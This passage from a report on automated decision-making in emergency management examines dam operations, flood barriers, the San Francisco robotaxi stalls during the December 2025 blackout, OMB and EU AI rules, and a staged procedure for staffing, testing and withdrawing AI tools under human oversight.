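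A commission of inquiry led by the judge Catherine Holmes concluded in 2012 that the engineers had breached the manual for about a day and a half by not switching to the strategy for protecting the city. It also found that their later report gave a misleading account of the strategies they had used. Yet a hydrologist who advised the commission, Mark Babister, judged that they had come close to the best result possible under the manual. The state's misconduct watchdog later cleared three engineers whom the commission had referred to it.

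Thousands of flood victims sued. Much of the case concerned whether the engineers should have acted on forecast rain or only on rain that had already fallen. In 2019 a judge in New South Wales found that the engineers should have used the forecasts and had been negligent. The state of Queensland and SunWater, one of the operators, agreed to pay 440 million Australian dollars. The other operator, Seqwater, appealed and won in 2021, when the Court of Appeal ruled that the claimants had not proved that its engineer fell short of the legal standard.

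Writing the software might have resolved this dispute years earlier, though the software could not have resolved it on the night. A programmer would have had to ask the dam's owners whether "predicted lake level" includes tomorrow's rain. An agency can get the same benefit without delegating any decisions, by trying to write its manual as a program and settling every question that comes up.

Fixed rules can be clear and still waste water. In December 2012 operators at Lake Mendocino in California released storm water as their manual required, although no further storm was in the forecast. A drought followed, and within a year the lake was very low. Researchers and the dam's operators have since developed forecast-informed reservoir operations. A program runs dozens of forecasts for the next 15 days and counts those in which the lake overfills. If the lake overfills in 12 of 60 forecasts and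 the agreed tolerance for that day is 10 percent, the program recommends releasing just enough water to bring the count down to 6. The tolerance is higher for days further ahead, when operators still have time to change the plan. In the winter of 2020 the method left about 19 percent more water in the lake than the old rules would have. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls flood releases there, still makes the decision.

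Errors in automatic gates can kill within minutes. In October 2020 a spillway gate at Cleveland Dam, near Vancouver, opened unexpectedly and sent a wave down the Capilano River that killed two people who were fishing. The regional authority traced the accident to a mistake in programming the gate's control system. The software followed fixed rules, which can be checked for mistakes, but someone has to do the checking.

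### What made full automation acceptable

Besides following fixed rules, the Maeslant gates and the fast settings on power lines both act by blocking a hazard. A false alarm therefore delays ships or blacks out homes, whereas an unnecessary dam release causes a flood. People chose the threshold beforehand, as with any trigger, and a public authority can change it. There was also evidence that waiting for a person was worse, based on the estimated rate of human error at the barrier and on simple physics for power lines. Staff remain responsible for reversing the action, and they have equipment and training for when the machine fails.

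A learned model could meet most of these conditions. The evidence would be the hardest to provide, because nobody could check every state the model might reach, and real surges are too rare to show how it behaves in them. The model could still advise a fixed rule. For example, engineers could let an AI forecast close a barrier earlier than the conventional forecast would, but never let it keep the gates open when the conventional forecast is above the threshold, so that an AI error could cause a needless closure but not a flood.

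### Applying the five questions

| | Closing the Maeslant barrier | Fast cut on a power line | Planned power shutoff | Dam release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | Many hours | A fraction of a second | A day or more | Days, or minutes in a flash flood |
| What do errors cost? | A false alarm costs millions of euros; a miss could flood a city | A false alarm causes an outage; a miss can start a fire | A false alarm can leave whole counties without power; a miss can start a fire | Either error can flood homes |
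| Can it be undone? | Yes, within hours | Yes, after an inspection | Yes, but inspections can take days | No |
| Can a person check it quickly? | Yes, by comparing the forecast with the threshold | Only afterwards | Partly | Only partly |
| Has anyone tested it on similar events? | Yearly closures, but few severe storms | Thousands of real faults | Only a few large shutoffs | Past floods, mostly in simulation |

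Agencies can let automated systems close flood barriers and make fast power cuts. The on-site team is part of a barrier's safety case and should be present at every closure. Nobody could watch each power cut, but people should decide when to turn on the fast-cut settings and when to restore power.

A named manager should decide on planned power shutoffs, using learned models to see which lines are most likely to start a fire. People should also decide on dam releases, except at dams where a flash flood leaves only minutes to act. There the gates could follow a fixed table of openings for each lake level, which engineers have tested in advance. Sirens would sound downstream before any gate moves. The same kind of table can be the fallback at larger dams, so that an operator who has lost contact with the engineers knows how far to open the gates.

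## Setting the rules for human oversight

Rotterdam's storm-surge barrier has a written threshold, a trained team and a legal limit on how often it may fail. Few of the AI products that emergency agencies buy come with anything similar. But agencies already have rules about who may decide what, and governments have begun to write rules for AI. Nearly all of these rules require a person to oversee the system. Hardly any deal with what happens when a system sends people more questions than they can answer, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025.

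### Rules that agencies already follow

When a wildfire grows beyond what local crews can handle, an outside management team often takes over. Before the team starts, the official responsible for the land, such as the supervisor of a national forest, gives the incoming commander a written delegation of authority. In this letter the official sets objectives and limits, such as requiring crews to ask before using bulldozers in a protected valley. The authority returns to the official when the team leaves.

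An agency could write the same kind of letter for software, listing what it may do alone, what needs approval and when its authority ends. A commander will usually notice a situation the letter doesn't cover and phone the official, but software will do so only if its developers programmed it to recognise such situations.

US wildland firefighters may refuse an assignment they consider too dangerous. A supervisor who then offers the job to another crew has to tell them that the first crew refused it, and why. Dispatchers who reject an AI recommendation could also pass on the rejection and the reason, so that if one dispatcher rejects a route because of a flooded underpass, the next shift doesn't accept it.

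FEMA allows only approved agencies to send phone alerts and requires each one to send a test message every month, which keeps at least one employee in practice. After the false missile alert of 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency began requiring two people for each alert. Pre-scripted messages, such as the templates described in the section on alerts, let agencies complete part of the approval before an emergency.

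Rules on generative AI range from a complete ban to permission to draft with approved tools. A usable rule specifies which tools are permitted, what data staff may enter and who checks the output. Greenberg and Anderson advise agencies to issue a policy, even if only an interim one.

After an exercise or a real disaster, agencies that follow the federal exercise programme write an after-action report with an improvement plan, which gives every fix an owner and a due date. An agency can handle a bad AI recommendation the same way. But these reports depend on good records, and in Altadena there was no record of what the commanders had said by phone.

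### US federal rules and FEMA

In April 2025 the White House's budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 on the use of AI in federal agencies. Its strictest rules cover high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact even if a person approves its output. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if an agency relies on it for the safety-critical functions of emergency services, critical infrastructure or traffic control. An agency that disagrees must explain why in writing.

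For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also train the operators, monitor the results, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a person. The system must have a fail-safe where feasible. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop using it.

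OMB does not require a person to approve every action. In a footnote, it accepts that an automated safety mechanism may have to act immediately, making it impracticable to wait for approval. This exception is sensible and would cover something like a flood siren. Agencies must still decide who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

FEMA has to follow these rules, but whether they cover one of its existing tools may depend on the words "principal basis". For several years FEMA has used image recognition on aerial pictures to narrow down which damaged homes its analysts need to examine. The software is probably the principal basis for the decision if homes it labels undamaged never reach an analyst, but probably not if an analyst still looks at every home before FEMA decides anything.

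Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that FEMA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was among those that published no update in time. DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July, with more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The department has retired one high-impact tool, a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water, that the previous inventory had listed as a pilot even though it had been in operation since September 2024. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so an agency can avoid those practices by calling a working system a pilot.

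The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses, although the department runs the US Wildland Fire Service. That list may be accurate if the department's fire models only advise commanders. But a commander who normally follows a model's advice is relying on it, even if the inventory doesn't classify the model as high-impact.

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. In *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. However, the directive says that waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, and OMB requires agencies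 to renew waivers of its minimum practices every year, report them within 30 days and normally publish a summary. Bowman's objection is therefore strongest for the department's own prohibitions, which go beyond OMB's list.

The memorandum has two larger gaps for disaster response. It binds only federal agencies, whereas counties and states make most of the decisions about evacuations, alerts and roads. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as automatic power cut-offs, most sirens, and dam gates like the one that opened by mistake near Vancouver. A county can borrow OMB's list of practices for free, but it should apply the list to fixed-rule systems as well.

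### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies and local authorities as well as national governments. Two of the uses it lists as high-risk are relevant to disaster response. One is AI that assesses emergency calls, or that dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances or sets their priority. The other is AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

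The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which few other laws mention. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

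These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. High-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply by August 2030. A dispatch centre that buys software today could therefore run it for several years before the oversight duty applies.

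Several decisions in a disaster seem to fall outside the EU's list of high-risk AI uses. Software that proposes evacuation zones does not dispatch anyone, and a model that forecasts a river does not manage the water supply. Like OMB, the EU excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the computer that closes the Maeslant barrier would not count as AI. The requirement that somebody can stop a system does not specify how many people an operator needs when 800 machines request decisions at once.

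### What Aspen Digital advises

Greenberg and Anderson's guidance for Aspen Digital is closer to the work of a county office because it comes from emergency managers. Its six principles are that AI should be human-centred, keep a human in the loop, and be transparent, scalable, adaptable and careful with resources. Its example of keeping a human in the loop is a jurisdiction where a language model checks plans against set criteria and an experienced planner validates the result. The guidance also recommends piloting AI before full use, making the chief executive or a deputy responsible for it, and having a person validate its output before anyone acts on it.

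That last recommendation suits plans and grant applications, which are not urgent. If it applied to everything, it would rule out a siren that sounds automatically when water reaches its base. OMB's footnote is better on this point. The guidance also sets no time limit for validation and doesn't cover what happens if nobody is free to do it.

Greenberg and Anderson also list 14 criteria for choosing a product, ranked by how often participants mentioned them. Performance is first and cost second. Risks of error or misuse are eleventh, and reliability, which includes whether the agency can continue its work if the technology fails, is twelfth. Participants may have taken reliability for granted, which would be a mistake because most products stop working without the internet, and Jensen and colleagues found that 68 percent of the companies don't publicly advertise round-the-clock technical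 help. Some of these companies may offer it in their contracts, so a buyer should ask.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request for confirmation and waits for a reply before proceeding.

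Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator the fullest account of what followed. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars sat stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

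Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all at dark signals, and in more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the service was small, and that it had not yet adapted them to the service's current size.

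The city's account is harsher. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a March 2026 hearing, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and responders once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. At an earlier hearing, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

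Some of the figures conflict less than they seem to. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is almost certainly the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there. The city counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, which matches the remaining 4 percent of Waymo's stops. The dispute is about whether the company could have prevented the jam and who should make sure it doesn't happen again.

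Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the software in Waymo's cars did not seem to have failed during the San Francisco blackout. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and he thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that regulators should set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no issue requiring new rules. It has since added an internal alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars there request help less often.

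Those changes address the cause, and Waymo's cars handled most of the dark signals without trouble. But at the hearing the company declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car, and without that number nobody outside the company can judge whether the next surge in requests would end differently. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake. People would then have most needed clear roads while the cars were sending the most requests to remote operators.

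### When requests arrive faster than answers

The arithmetic of such a surge is simple. Suppose 20 reviewers each clear one request a minute, and 30 requests arrive every minute. The queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 requests are waiting. Because the team clears 20 a minute, the next request to arrive waits 300 / 20 = 15 minutes. In general, for a surge that has lasted T minutes,

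wait = T × (arrivals per minute − reviews per minute) / reviews per minute

Here the wait for review grows by half a minute every minute. After 13 minutes, the wait and the review together take seven and a half minutes, the point at which review stopped being worthwhile in the worked example on judging delegation. By that reckoning, review would do more harm than good from then on, even if every reviewer worked perfectly.

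A backlog of requests clears slowly, even after more reviewers join or the surge ends. If 10 more reviewers join after half an hour, the queue stops growing, but it still holds 300 requests, and a new request waits 10 minutes. If instead the surge ends and arrivals fall to 10 a minute, the original team needs another half hour to clear the queue.

Delays begin before arrivals exceed capacity, especially in a small office. Suppose one reviewer needs a minute per request on average, and both arrivals and review times vary at random. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is u / (1 − u) minutes, which is one minute for a reviewer who is busy half the time, four minutes at 80 percent and nine at 90 percent. Idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees a reviewer idle half the day may think the job is overstaffed.

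An operator facing a surge in requests can ask for quicker reviews, but people who get less time catch fewer errors. It can also put urgent requests first, as Waymo says it now does with operational problems. A car blocking a fire engine can then come ahead of one beside an empty pavement, though the queue is no shorter.

Grouping requests works best when they have a common cause. If one answer about a blacked-out district settles three requests, then 30 requests a minute need only 10 reviews, and 20 reviewers have time to spare. But one wrong answer then misdirects three cars, so the operator should assign grouped requests to its most experienced reviewers.

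People size review teams as if requests came independently. On an ordinary day, one self-driving car needs help with a broken signal and another with roadworks. In a disaster, one event makes them all need help at once, and it may also cut off the reviewers' power or keep them from getting to work. A county would have the same problem if its software needed approval for crew moves, road closures and evacuation zones on the night of its worst fire.

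### Who decides, how fast, and with how many people

A workable oversight procedure has eight steps: name the decision-maker, set a time limit, choose the fallback, staff for peak demand, run the system alongside people, log every override, practise working without the system, and set the conditions for withdrawing it. The order matters. For example, a county that buys software to propose evacuation zones during a wildfire can't work out how many reviewers it needs until it knows how quickly they must answer.

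The county first names the position that approves a zone, such as the sheriff's duty commander, and a deputy for when that person is busy or asleep. The rule should also state who may switch the software off. San Francisco officials had to ask for robotaxis to be switched off because the state regulates them and the city can't, as a city supervisor complained in a hearing that The Voice of San Francisco covered. An agency can check whether it has neglected to name an approver by asking three employees separately who approves a zone. Different answers mean that nobody knows, which was roughly the case in Los Angeles County because its policies contradicted each other.

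The county sets the time limit by working backwards from when the hazard will arrive. If a fire is an hour away, residents need 15 minutes to wake up and pack and 30 to drive out, and the alert takes 5 to send and deliver, then 10 minutes remain for the decision. The county could give the commander five minutes and the deputy the other five. Where nobody has set a limit, the log will include proposals that stayed open for an hour or were approved after the fire arrived.

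Orr County's fallback could be the stronger warning suggested in the section on evacuation orders, sent automatically once the commander's five minutes are up. In December 2025, Waymo's fallback was for its cars to wait in place. That is safe for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars doing it can jam a city, so an agency should ask what its fallback does when every request times out at once. Staff who don't know what the software does when nobody answers have left that decision to the vendor.

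The number of reviewers an agency needs depends on the worst event it plans for. If a replay of the county's largest fire produces three proposals a minute and each takes two minutes to check, six people would be busy constantly, and the county would need more than six to keep the wait short. A county with only one emergency manager could have the software merge neighbouring zones into one proposal, arrange for other counties' staff to review remotely, or use the software only as a map, with no proposals to approve.

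Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, whose Forest Service fights wildfires, said cuts to staff and contract support had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI agents to work with minimal privileges, report back and be monitored continuously. A customs official at the same event still favoured a human in the loop. Rojas is right that an agency shouldn't promise reviews it can't staff, and his alternative suits tasks that people can reverse. But an agency without reviewers should not use the software to decide on irreversible actions. FEMA may soon have the same problem. GAO found that it had cut its workforce in 2025 and 2026 without basing the cuts on an analysis of the staff it needs.

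Understaffing is visible in the review log before its effects reach the public. Waits for review lengthen with the size of the event, and then the reviews become suspiciously short because tired reviewers facing a long queue start approving whatever comes next.

### Running the system beside people

Before anyone relies on the software, the county should run it for at least one fire season without acting on its proposals. The commander decides without seeing them, while the software records what it proposes and when. Afterwards, staff compare the commander's decisions and the software's proposals with where the fire went. Greenberg and Anderson call this shadow testing and consider it, like exercises, a low-risk way to try new tools. In its memorandum, OMB suggests that agencies unable to inspect a vendor's model feed it their own cases and study the answers.

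If a model makes no bad proposals during a season of twenty fires, the county can be 95 percent confident only that the model's error rate is below about 14 percent. Replaying old fires adds cases, as long as the vendor did not train the model on them. A shadow run on small fires also can't show whether proposals will pile up faster than reviewers can check them, so the county should replay its worst night at full speed with real reviewers. An agency that skips these tests usually has only the vendor's accuracy figures from other places.

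Once the software is in use, the log should record every proposal, the time it appeared, the time and content of the answer, and the reason for any change. It should also include proposals that timed out and zones that people added because the software had missed them. Without the added zones, the log would include the software's false alarms but not its misses.

If a reviewer never overrides the software, the software may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking it. You can't tell which from the log alone, but you can find out with a drill. Airport security uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether the screeners notice. Orr County could plant 20 wrong proposals in an exercise, such as a zone upwind of the fire. If the reviewers catch only 8, their catch rate is 40 percent, the level at which review lost all its value in the earlier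 worked example. The county should then change the screen, the training or the workload before it relies on the reviewers again. A log with no reasons, or with the same reason pasted into every entry, is another sign that people have stopped paying attention.

### Drilling without it, and withdrawing it

People lose skills they no longer use. In *Keeping humans in the loop*, the emergency managers Kates and Martuscello favour working with AI agents but insist that staff must still be able to do the tasks by hand or in some other way, partly because many of the strongest AI systems need a connection to a remote data centre.

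At least once a year, someone should switch off the software in the middle of an exercise without warning the staff, and the county should measure how long they take to choose the zones from a paper map. If they take 25 minutes and the software normally takes 2, commanders need to know that they must start 23 minutes earlier whenever the connection looks unreliable. Agencies that have neglected manual practice tend to discover it through small problems, such as a paper map that predates the new housing estate or a radio procedure that only a retired employee remembers. Increases in the manual time from year to year are a clearer sign of neglect.

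The last step is to decide, before the software is in use, when the county would stop using it. During an event, for instance, the county could withdraw the software when the average wait for a review passes three minutes, or when a data feed has sent nothing for ten minutes. In the queue example, a three-minute rule would have taken effect six minutes into the surge. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the surge to the suspension. Stopping also takes planning. Waymo had to park its cars and bring them back in waves, and a county that switches off its software needs people ready to take over the work.

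Between events, the county might also withdraw the software if it misses a zone that the fire then reaches, if reviewers fail the planted-error test twice, or if staffing falls below the number the plan assumed. If the model changes, it should go back to shadow testing. OMB takes a similar view of significant modifications, which it defines as changes that make earlier evaluations misleading. The contract has to require the vendor to report such changes, or the county may never learn of them.

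Agencies do withdraw AI systems when a rule requires it. Before the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage. Where an agency has set no conditions for withdrawal, a system tends to stay in use after a failure while people argue about whether the failure was bad enough to justify withdrawal. Renewing a temporary exemption each year with the same justification and no new test is a sign of the same neglect.
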